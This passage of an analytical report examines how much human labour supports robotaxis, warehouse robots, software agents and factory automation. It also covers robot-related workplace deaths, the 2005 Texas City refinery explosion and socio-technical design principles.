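| 6 repairs of 4 hours | 24 |
| Vendor's engineer on site for four weeks | 160 |
| Total | 186 |

The company could report 500 hours of robot work for every hour of human help if it counted only interventions. Including repairs lowers the figure to 38, and adding the hours worked by the vendor's engineer lowers it to about 5.

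## Human help recorded for robotaxis, warehouse robots and software agents

Robotaxi operators have published how many people are on duty to help a fleet of known size, a figure that is missing for most lights-out factories. Streets are less orderly than a factory floor, and a stopped car can block other people's way, but the staffing question is the same as for a row of presses, namely how many people are needed to help a given number of machines. Developers of software agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, have also published figures on human help, though they define it in several ways.

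### Seven companies answer a senator

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that operate self-driving cars or trucks. His office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies have people who help vehicles remotely, using similar procedures. The vehicle's software does the driving. When it cannot interpret something, it sends a request to a person, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The software checks whether the suggestion is safe before following it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares this to the advice a dispatcher gives a human truck driver, for example about an unusual road closure. At Motional, a car stuck at a congested pick-up point may propose its own plan, which the remote agent approves or replaces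 with another, such as two lane changes in a row.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way signal delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140 milliseconds | 8¼ hours, with 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
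| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | 7½ hours at the desk |
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not given |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive its cars remotely. They may do so only when every other remedy has failed and the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says that a car in an awkward position would otherwise have to wait for someone to come and move it. A company that forbids remote driving may therefore need more roadside staff.

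Waymo's tool for creeping forward also comes close to direct control. It moves a car that has stopped on a fast road fully onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles, and Waymo had never used it outside training. The less direct help from Waymo's agents ranges from checking whether a passenger has left a car dirty, which hardly counts as help with driving, to suggesting a way around an obstacle.

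Signal delay also matters more for remote control than for remote advice. A person steering from a distance reacts to a picture that is already out of date, whereas a car that has stopped at a road closure can wait a few seconds for advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It treats the range of delays in the table as a serious risk, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. The concern is more convincing for Tesla, which did not disclose its delay, than for companies that only advise.

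Several of the companies' vehicles pull over if they lose the connection. Markey's staff took this as a sign that the vehicles rely on people, while the companies said it showed the opposite, because a vehicle can reach a safe state unaided. Both can be right, since a truck that leaves the freeway safely when nobody answers doesn't depend on a remote worker for safety but still needs one to complete the delivery. As with jidoka in a factory, the machine can stop itself, but someone still has to get it going again.

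### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent. The fleet drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

This ratio assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road, but at any moment some will be charging, parked or in for repair. If cars average 20 mph while driving, 4 million miles a week take 200,000 hours, so on average about 1,190 cars are moving at once, or about 17 per agent.

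Waymo also needs to employ more agents than it has on duty at any one time. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Seventy desks would take about 294 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The number of cars per agent can therefore be 43, 17 or 10, depending on which cars and which agents one counts.

| Measure, from Waymo's figures for February 2026 | Cars per agent |
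|---|---|
| Whole fleet, agents on duty | 43 |
| Cars moving at a typical moment (assuming 20 mph), agents on duty | 17 |
| Whole fleet, all agents employed (assuming 40-hour weeks) | 10 |

Even the lowest of these ratios represents a large saving in labour. Seventy agents on duty around the clock for a week work 11,760 hours, about 6% of the 200,000 hours that human drivers would have spent driving. The real saving is probably larger, because taxi drivers also spend part of their shifts waiting for passengers.

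The agents' hours come to about 1.8 minutes per ride. This is the most help a ride could have received on average, since it includes time agents spent waiting for requests. But this limit is too loose to show how independent the cars are. If each answer took 30 seconds, 1.8 minutes could mean three or four answers per ride, or one answer every twenty rides with agents idle most of the time.

Ratios for other companies are harder to interpret. In the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) of Pony AI, a Chinese operator, chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said the company was on track to have one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of the year. He did not say whether this target counted only assistants on duty or all those employed. Pony AI's newest cars in Guangzhou averaged 23 orders a day. If the ratio refers to staffed desks, each desk would support 690 rides a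 day at that rate, compared with about 816 at Waymo. The two companies would then be closer than their ratios of 30 and 43 vehicles per assistant suggest.

Fleet sizes have grown since then. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* puts Waymo's fleet at around 4,000 cars later in 2026 but doesn't give a new count of agents. Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty to keep the February ratio, and if it still had 70, each would support about 57 cars.

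Tesla had 578 vehicles registered for its robotaxi service in Texas, up from 181 at the end of July. At least 158 have no steering wheel or pedals, but it is unclear how many of the others carry a supervisor on board. In California, all of Tesla's robotaxis still have a safety driver. Counting only remote staff per vehicle would make a fleet with safety drivers look highly automated, although each car uses at least as much labour as an ordinary taxi.

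### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo and May Mobility called this confidential business information, and May Mobility added that the companies' numbers would not be comparable because nobody has standardised them. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but each could still publish its own figure every year using a fixed definition.

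In its reply to Markey, Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives. It said that a car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. If so, counting requests would overstate the need for people. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, though it would have excluded the requests that cars resolved themselves.

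Waymo did disclose that requests for help grow more slowly than miles driven, because software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. This fits the view that human help is a passing stage, but without a starting value or a rate of decline, outsiders cannot estimate when the help might become negligible.

Motional reported that in 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles. After the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. The company also uses human-reviewed paths as training data so that the next version of a car can manage without the help.

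A falling share doesn't show that the cars need less help overall. Suppose the cars needed help 100 times over a given distance in 2022, 90 times for obstacles and 10 times for other reasons. If the other requests stayed at 10 over the same distance, obstacles must now account for fewer than one, and total help has fallen by almost 90%. If the total stayed at 100, other requests have risen from 10 to 94. Motional's percentages fit both cases. The first is more plausible if Motional still drives on similar streets, and the second is possible if it has moved to harder ones.

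Passengers can't tell by watching whether a remote worker has helped the car. The Understanding Robots writer rode in a Zoox that came to a road sign blocking its lane, reversed about 100 feet and changed lanes. The software might have found that path alone or followed a remote worker's suggestion.

The companies also claimed that their software rejects unsafe advice. Markey's staff pointed to a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. This case shows that the software's check can fail, but not how often. Remote agents can introduce mistakes, as the circuit-board inspectors did, so counts of interventions should include the outcome of each one.

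### Waiting, fatigue and failures that stop many cars

Robotaxi companies pool their remote agents, much like the repairers in the machine-interference model. At Waymo, an agent who has finished helping one car returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any other car. Agents answer requests within seconds on average. However, they can answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle, and a specialised team in the United States handles collisions and contacts with the police.

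To keep the queue short, Zoox also monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. A factory could similarly stop a few machines when its technicians are overloaded. Neither the fan-out formula nor the basic interference model includes this option. A short average wait is weak evidence of adequate staffing, because the company may have achieved it by carrying fewer passengers.

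The working hours in the table suggest that the companies think differently about fatigue. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, in addition to lunch. Aurora assigns its specialists to 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. Different tasks may justify the difference, since a specialist who receives few requests spends most of a shift waiting, although Bainbridge thought people were bad at waiting with little to do. None of the companies published error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether people make more mistakes late in a long shift.

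These arrangements handle requests that arrive more or less independently, but in Wuhan, China, a failure stopped at least 100 robotaxis at once. At one assistant per 30 cars, 100 cars would have three or four assistants. If four assistants spent 5 minutes on each car, the last passengers would wait about two hours. The wait could be longer if the failure also cut the connection to the cars or if the cars would not move without someone on site.

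Waymo has four operations centres, two of them in the Philippines, and transfers work automatically if one fails. This protects against a power cut in one building but not against a faulty software version in every car. A company with enough staff to handle a fault across its whole fleet would have most of them idle the rest of the time.

### Depots and roadsides

Remote agents attracted the senator's attention, but Waymo describes them as a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet. Its letter also lists mechanics, electricians who maintain chargers, service specialists who prepare the cars, security staff, facilities managers and professional drivers who test the technology. Waymo puts the number of jobs in the cities it serves at "hundreds", but doesn't make clear whether that is per city or in total.

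The difference matters more than refining the remote ratio. If Waymo's operations needed 200 people in each of its six cities, 1,200 people would support 3,000 cars, or one person for every two and a half cars. Adding the 294 remote agents estimated above would change that only to about one person for every two cars. Some of the jobs on Waymo's list, such as building depots, are temporary, and an ordinary taxi fleet would need some of the others too.

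Other companies' employees do much of this work. Waymo refers to "AV operations partners" in its cities, and it oversees its agents in the Philippines through vendors. A count of Waymo's own employees would miss many of the people its cars depend on, just as a count of a manufacturer's employees would miss integrators and maintenance contractors. Employing agents abroad may also lower the hourly cost of help, so a fall in spending on remote assistance may not mean that the cars need less of it.

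Leah Kaplan and colleagues at George Washington University have studied the whole workforce of a robotaxi service. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, summarises two of their papers. Their 2026 paper uses occupational data, observations and interviews to trace what happens to a taxi driver's tasks. The service splits some among several roles, combines others into a new or larger job, and adds jobs that exist only to support the automation. For example, a robotaxi company needs separate arrangements for driving, noticing a strange noise, wiping the seats and calming a lost passenger, all of which a taxi driver does.

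In the 2024 paper's modelled scenarios, replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis cuts frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, depending on staffing ratios. The assumptions are based on observations of commercial services, documents and interviews with 27 experts. Nobody has yet measured such a loss in a city. Even so, the range is a better estimate of the labour saved than the 94% found by comparing only remote agents with drivers, because it includes the people who clean, repair and rescue the cars.

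### Remote help for warehouse robots

People give similar remote help to robots in some warehouses. When a robot arm lifts parcels from a mixed pile, its software may fail to detect where one parcel ends and the next begins. The software then sends a picture to a person, who marks a place to grip, and the arm tries again. Plus One Robotics, an American company, sells robots with this kind of supervision. The company has a commercial interest in its claims about how many robots one person can supervise, and a buyer would want to know how often the robots need help, how long each answer takes and how much work people still do on the warehouse floor.

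One person can support many robots because each answer is so short. In a hypothetical warehouse, each robot picks 1,000 parcels an hour, needs help with 1% of them, and gets each answer in 10 seconds. Each robot therefore uses 100 seconds of a person's time per hour, so one person could in theory support 36 robots, or about 25 if the company kept that person busy no more than 70% of the time. If the robots learned from the answers and needed help with only 0.2% of parcels, the theoretical limit would rise to 180.

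Requests for help may not fall steadily. If a retailer introduces shiny bags that confuse the cameras, or adds thousands of new products before Christmas, requests will probably jump, as they do when a factory changes products. A yearly average would hide this. Remote workers also cannot pick up a parcel from the floor or replace a torn suction cup. If better software removes only the requests that remote workers can answer, the floor staff will have as much work as before.

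### Steps, tasks and shares of work by software agents

Software agents don't need people to pick up parcels, so they should be able to run with less human help than warehouse robots. Published measures of how much help they need differ in what was counted and who counted it.

| Who measured it | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Steps an agent takes before a person has to intervene | At most 10 steps for 68% of agents in use |
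| OpenAI, September 2026 | Successful agent tasks of 4–8 hours in which a person intervened | More than half |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of the company's AI research and development that its model leads | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) reports a survey of practitioners who build agents for real use and interviews with some of the teams. Limiting an agent to ten steps can reflect caution as well as inability, because a company may want a person to approve a refund that the agent could have issued. The survey predates most of the models in use by late 2026, so it is not a reliable estimate of what agents can do now.

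OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks lasting 4–8 hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks. If the agents had succeeded at 60% of all tasks of this length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The figure also doesn't measure how much help people gave, which could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of work.

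Anthropic's index, published in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the rise reflects a real change in who does the work, it is strong evidence that people are giving up tasks they recently did themselves. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index does not record how many hours people spent supervising. Claude's share could rise whether people spend as long checking the results as they once spent producing them, or almost no time at all.

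In a July 2026 account by Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, one engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows. Spread evenly over an eight-hour day, that is less than ten minutes for each. A single account does not show how common this ratio is or which kinds of work allow it. Code is easier to supervise this lightly than robot work, because a computer can run thousands of tests on a change before a person looks at it, while a robot cannot test a grip a thousand times on the part it is about to load.

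#### Reviewing what the agents write

Much of the supervision in software happens after the work is done, through code review, in which a programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a shared program. If a person still has to read every change, review limits how much labour agents can save.

Suppose a team makes 10 changes a week, each taking 4 hours to write and half an hour to review, for a total of 45 hours. With agents, each change takes a quarter of an hour to specify and still half an hour to review, so the same 10 changes need 7½ hours. If the team responds by making 60 changes a week, it works 45 hours again and produces six times as many changes, but it spends two-thirds of that time on review.

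An AI model can also help review the code. If it only comments and a person still reads everything, it may catch more errors but saves little time. Letting it approve simple changes alone saves more. That works if its mistakes differ from those of the agent that wrote the code, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same fault.

### Less help per task, more tasks

Total human help can rise even as each task needs less of it. Companies usually report falling interventions per task while working to increase the number of tasks.

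A growing fleet can need more human assistants even if the number of vehicles per assistant stays the same. Pony AI had just over 900 vehicles at the time of its 2025 call, which would need about 30 assistants at a ratio of one to 30. By the end of September 2026 it had 2,768, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. At the same ratio, that fleet would need about 92 assistants. To manage with 30, each assistant would have had to support three times as many vehicles within a year. If Waymo grew from 3,000 to 4,000 cars and each car drove as much as before, requests per mile would have to fall by a quarter to keep the total number of requests unchanged. Waymo says that requests grow more slowly than miles, but the total could still be rising.

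Work inside robotaxi companies has therefore probably increased, but total work across all taxi services depends on how many human drivers the cars replace. If robotaxis only take over existing rides, Kaplan's models imply that frontline jobs fall by more than half. Frontline jobs would return to their old level if total rides grew to 2.3 times the original number, assuming a 57% reduction in jobs per ride, or to 4.2 times, assuming a 76% reduction.

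Growth of that size seems unlikely in the short run. Salvador cites the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in China and the United States, although the gap has narrowed. The world's commercial robotaxi fleet had only about 8,000 vehicles at the end of 2025, too few to have changed how much people travel. The outcome is less certain for software, because demand for code may grow much faster than demand for taxi rides, and asking an agent for another change costs little.

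The different kinds of human work will not shrink at the same rate. Requests for advice should fall as the software improves. Cleaning cars, maintaining tyres and handling charging cables depend on the number of cars and how far they drive, so better driving software does little to reduce this work. If a fleet doubled and needed half as much advice per mile, the remote staff would be as busy as before, but the depots would have twice as many cars to clean.

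## Accidents and failed attempts at full automation

Companies mostly publish figures about machines that kept running. When an automated plant fails or somebody dies at work, journalists and government investigators also ask who maintained the machines, how many people were on duty and how rushed they were.

### General Motors at Hamtramck

In 1985 General Motors (GM) opened a car plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, a web page based on press reports of the time. Robots painted cars and fitted parts, while computers sent the machines data on which parts belonged on which car.

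According to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991), the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller described robots that painted each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and body parts went on the wrong cars because the computers gave incorrect instructions. The University of Texas' *Results* adds that robots smashed cars and carts often broke down. The monitoring computers also produced more data than workers had time to read, so they could not adjust the robots in time.

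Most of these failures look like bad engineering. A robot that sprays its neighbour has been programmed or positioned wrongly, and a worker watching it could only have stopped it sooner. Plant manager Larry Tibbitts recalled that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology improved production. People presumably took over some of the discarded machines' work, but even if they did it better than faulty robots, they might not have done it better than robots that worked properly.

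The unread data fits the socio-technical explanation better. The plant had the measurements and the workers, but nobody had organised the work so that people could use what the computers recorded. The University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* also blames GM's haste, which left managers and workers too little time to master the equipment. If each of the 260 robots had one fault a month, technicians would have faced almost nine faults a day, whereas a trial with 26 robots would have produced fewer than one a day. Ford and Chrysler automated more slowly, by this account because they were nearly bankrupt, not because they had foreseen GM's problems.

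The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* compares Hamtramck with NUMMI, an old GM plant in Fremont, California, that Toyota managed as a joint venture. Toyota organised workers into teams, simplified their job categories and gave them more power to stop the line, instead of turning NUMMI into a high-tech factory. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of these practices from the benefit of avoiding unproved robots, because NUMMI did both.

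Hamtramck was part of GM's investment programme of almost $45 billion, which the Tuck School of Business calls ill-conceived from the start. GM's market share fell from 48% to 36% under the chief executive who pursued the programme, although buyers' opinions of the cars must explain some of that fall. Weber (2026), in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*, reports that GM still uses robots at the site, now called Factory Zero, and recently deployed collaborative robots there.

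### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla later bought the NUMMI plant and set out to build its Model 3 there with far more automation than Toyota had used. It planned to use robots for final assembly, which it expected to lower costs, according to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. Final assembly includes the wiring and interior work that carmakers have yet to automate.

Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018. SupplyChainBrain reports that chief executive Elon Musk, when asked, agreed that robots had slowed production and said Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) describes his return to human workers. They presumably took over mainly in final assembly and in transporting parts, where the plan had relied on robots and conveyors.

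Musk's admission is more credible than praise for the robots would have been, because less than a year earlier he had boasted that they would give Tesla an advantage. But it is one executive's explanation of a missed target, and Business Standard describes the robots as only one of the causes. Nobody published a comparison of the same assembly step with and without robots.

The scrapped conveyor network is also weak evidence that production needs people, since a simpler one might have worked. Both carmakers tried to introduce many untested machines and reach full output at the same time. Their failures show that the machines of 1985 and 2018 could not do the planned work under those conditions, and that managers had overestimated them. It remains unclear whether better machines, introduced more slowly, could do that work.

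### Deaths inside the guards

Robots can also harm the people who keep them running. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing.

| Circumstance mentioned in the record | Deaths out of 41 |
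|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 |
| Mobile robot | 7 |
| Robot hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Maintenance on the robot in progress | 24 |
| Clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting | 12 |

The maintenance figures are minimums because many descriptions were too short to include what the victim was doing. Of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards, when records were more detailed, 16 involved maintenance. The total is probably too low as well. Researchers at the same government institute had earlier counted at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. The total depends heavily on the search method and the definition of a robot.

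Factories normally keep people away from an industrial robot with a fence, or with a light beam that stops the robot when someone crosses it. Anyone who clears a jam or replaces a gripper has to go past these guards. ISHN reports that, according to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), many accidents happen during programming, testing, set-up and adjustment, when a worker may be within the robot's reach.

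In July 1984 a robot pinned a 34-year-old machine operator against a fixed steel pole. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that he had 15 years' experience and that many people at the company considered him among the most skilled with its two robots. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), the safeguards were probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry, and none of the workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole.

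A stationary robot may start moving when it receives a signal, and the person fixing it can trigger that signal by accident. In one case Layne describes, someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him. Jidoka does not remove this danger, because each stop brings a person to a machine that may restart unless someone cuts the power.

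Newer records cover injuries as well as deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found that 355 of 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 happened in manufacturing, but manufacturers also used 89% of the robots.

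*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 injury claims. Industrial mechanics filed 56 of them, the fourth most of any occupation. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power. Switching a robot off doesn't remove every danger, because a person can still fall while working on it or strain their back lifting part of it.

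### Lockout and the pressure to skip it

Lockout is the standard way to keep a machine from restarting during work on it. The worker disconnects every source of power and puts a personal padlock on each switch or valve so that nobody else can turn it back on. The worker then releases stored energy, such as compressed air, and tries the controls to confirm that the machine will not start. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on traditional industrial robots.

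Frequent small faults make lockout time-consuming. Suppose a jam takes 1 minute to clear, and lockout and restarting add 6 minutes. Few managers would notice the extra time from one jam per shift, but twenty jams would add two hours. A supervisor who still expects the usual output is in effect asking workers to skip the procedure, even if the written rules forbid it.

Skipping it also usually causes no harm. To use invented numbers, if a robot moved unexpectedly in one out of 50,000 entries, a worker who entered 20 times a shift for 220 shifts a year would on average go more than 11 years without seeing it happen. A company with 100 such workers would have almost nine unexpected movements a year. A worker could therefore conclude from experience that the shortcut was safe, even though the company's records would show otherwise. Layne's data do not show how often haste was the reason for a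 death.

Removing the causes of jams reduces lost time and how often workers have to enter the robot's fenced area. Designers can also let workers clear jams from outside the fence. Neither change helps with programming and some troubleshooting, which workers must do with the robot powered on. For these tasks, factories run the robot slowly and use a switch that stops it when the worker lets go, so the worker's safety depends on a control system that may be faulty.

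### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which drew on 370 interviews, traces the explosion to the restart of a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The control-room operator had the kind of job that Bainbridge described, although no robot was involved.

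Before the restart, operators had reported that the tower's level gauge and the sight glass used to check it needed repair. Supervisors postponed work on the gauge because the schedule left too little time. On 22 March, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because the unit was about to start, then initialled a form stating that the tests were complete.

The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, set slightly higher, did not. The crew kept filling past the first alarm and stopped when the gauge read 99%. The day crew resumed at 9:51 a.m. after a poor handover and a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go. The procedure required operators to let liquid out through a control valve, but the day operator kept it closed for about three hours.

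| Time | Level shown by the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Night, when filling stopped | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. Once liquid had submerged it, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower heated up. Between 11:16 and 1:04, the liquid level rose by 91 feet while the reading fell by about 9 inches. Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have exposed the problem, but the control screen did not make the imbalance clear.

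At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves, which released the liquid into a drum. The drum's chimney opened into the air, with no flare to burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some of them as close as 121 feet to the drum.

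One control room operator was running three process units that day, including the one being started up. A staffing assessment had recommended a second operator whenever that unit was started up. BP's guidelines also called for extra experienced staff during start-ups, because the refinery's previous owner had found that incidents were ten times as likely then. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with comparable knowledge replaced him.

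The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2007) reports that investigators concluded fatigue contributed to the valve error. No federal rule or industry standard limited such schedules, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry write one.

Managers had created many of these conditions. BP set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Managers were also wrongly reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

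BP's own report emphasised that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). This was true, but if BP had only replaced the operator, the next one would have had the same gauge, screen and shifts. If it had only replaced the gauge, the plant would still have had a management that started units with known faults and accepted forms for unfinished tests, and neither change would have moved the trailers away from the drum.

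Advocates of automation can also cite Texas City, where the tower had no separate device to cut off the feed when the liquid rose too high. Such a device could have prevented the overflow even if no one noticed the danger, but someone would have had to test it, and a supervisor had just stopped the tests of much simpler alarms. Moving the trailers was the remedy that depended least on people or instruments working well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that a Wisconsin refinery that exploded in 2018 had moved its contractors' trailers out and, from 2013, required blast-resistant ones during maintenance shutdowns.

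### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person closest to a failed machine with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is one of Elish's main examples. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a critical tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

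In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they made the wrong correction. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so loss of flying skill may have contributed. Under US certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then cannot cope, the failure is considered the pilot's alone.

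Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea and relied partly on headlines, so the cases do not show how often people take the blame unfairly. The official investigations of both accidents also identified causes beyond the operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. After Texas City, OSHA fined BP $21 million.

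One argument for giving a named person responsibility is that it can improve conduct before anything goes wrong, because that person has a reason to insist on proper checks. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society. Texas City gives the argument some support. The lead operator on the day shift was not clearly responsible for leading the start-up. BP's safety review also required senior managers to authorise a restart, but nobody carried out the review because the coordinator did not know it applied to this unit.

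But signatures alone did not help. On a supervisor's instructions, a trainee initialled statements that staffing was adequate and that the crew had corrected any unsafe conditions. Unlike a senior manager, the trainee could hardly have postponed the start-up. Naming a responsible person is therefore most likely to improve conduct if that person has the authority to delay the work and enough time and information to judge whether to do so; otherwise, it mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

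### Accidents that leave no record

Even a thorough accident report cannot show how often the same conditions did not lead to an accident. To estimate the danger of starting the tower with a faulty gauge and a tired crew, investigators would need to know how many similar start-ups had ended safely. According to Oil & Gas Journal, BP had not investigated earlier abnormal start-ups of the unit, so the company had learned little from them. Layne's count of 41 deaths has the same limitation, because nobody recorded how many times workers entered a robot's space and left unharmed.

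Accident records also leave out injuries that automation prevented. Suppose a robot takes over a press that injured one worker's hand every year, and the robot injures one mechanic in 20 years. There are 19 fewer injuries, but a search for robot accidents finds only the mechanic's. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that found evidence that robots reduced the physical intensity of work by 4% and disability by 5%. In their own Ohio data, robot-related claims fell by 51% over 20 years. They suggest that better safety standards contributed, but they could not calculate a rate because they had no count of robots or working hours. In aviation, as Elish acknowledges, automation has made flying much safer overall.

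Accidents that people prevented are just as hard to count. If an operator at Texas City had distrusted the gauge and stopped the feed at noon, the only record might have been a line in the shift log.

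## Methods for assessing the whole system, and what the law requires

In a socio-technical assessment, an assessor asks the questions an accident investigator would ask, both before a factory buys a machine and once it is running. The assessor first decides what the system includes, for example only the robot, the whole packing line, or the line plus its night shift and maintenance contractor. The assessor then describes how people do the work now and how they would do it with the new machine, and compares several ways of dividing the tasks.

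*Undertaking sociotechnical evaluations of health information technologies* describes this approach as most suitable where a technology and the work around it keep changing each other, and less useful where cause and effect are simple. For example, a factory that replaces a worn motor with an identical one has little to assess, but buying its first palletising cell, a robot that stacks boxes on pallets, changes the jobs of packers, technicians and forklift drivers.

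### Clegg's principles

In 2000 Chris Clegg, who later founded the Socio-Technical Centre at the University of Leeds, published 19 principles for designing socio-technical systems. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) restates them in three groups. Seven "meta-principles" describe design in general: it concerns whole systems, depends on values, involves choices, should meet the needs of the business, its users and their managers, is a long social process, is shaped by society, and has no single best answer. Six "content" principles concern the system itself, and an assessor can turn each into a question.

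| Clegg's content principle | Question at a palletising cell |
|---|---|
| Core processes should be integrated | Does one team handle a pallet from packing to loading, or do faults get lost between departments? |
| Design involves several ways of allocating tasks between people and machines | Who handles torn boxes, and could the robot do it on quiet days? |
| Components should fit together | Does the bonus scheme reward workers for keeping a faulty cell running? |
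| Systems should be simple and make problems visible | Can a worker see why the robot has stopped? |
| People should control problems at their source | Can the packer who notices weak glue correct it? |
| The means of doing a task should be flexible | May the night crew clear a jam differently from the day crew, within safety limits? |

The other six principles cover the design process. Design work is itself a socio-technical system that managers and users should own. It needs evaluation, training across disciplines, resources and political support. An assessor would check whether operators took part before the factory chose the robot, and whether anyone has a budget for changes after installation.

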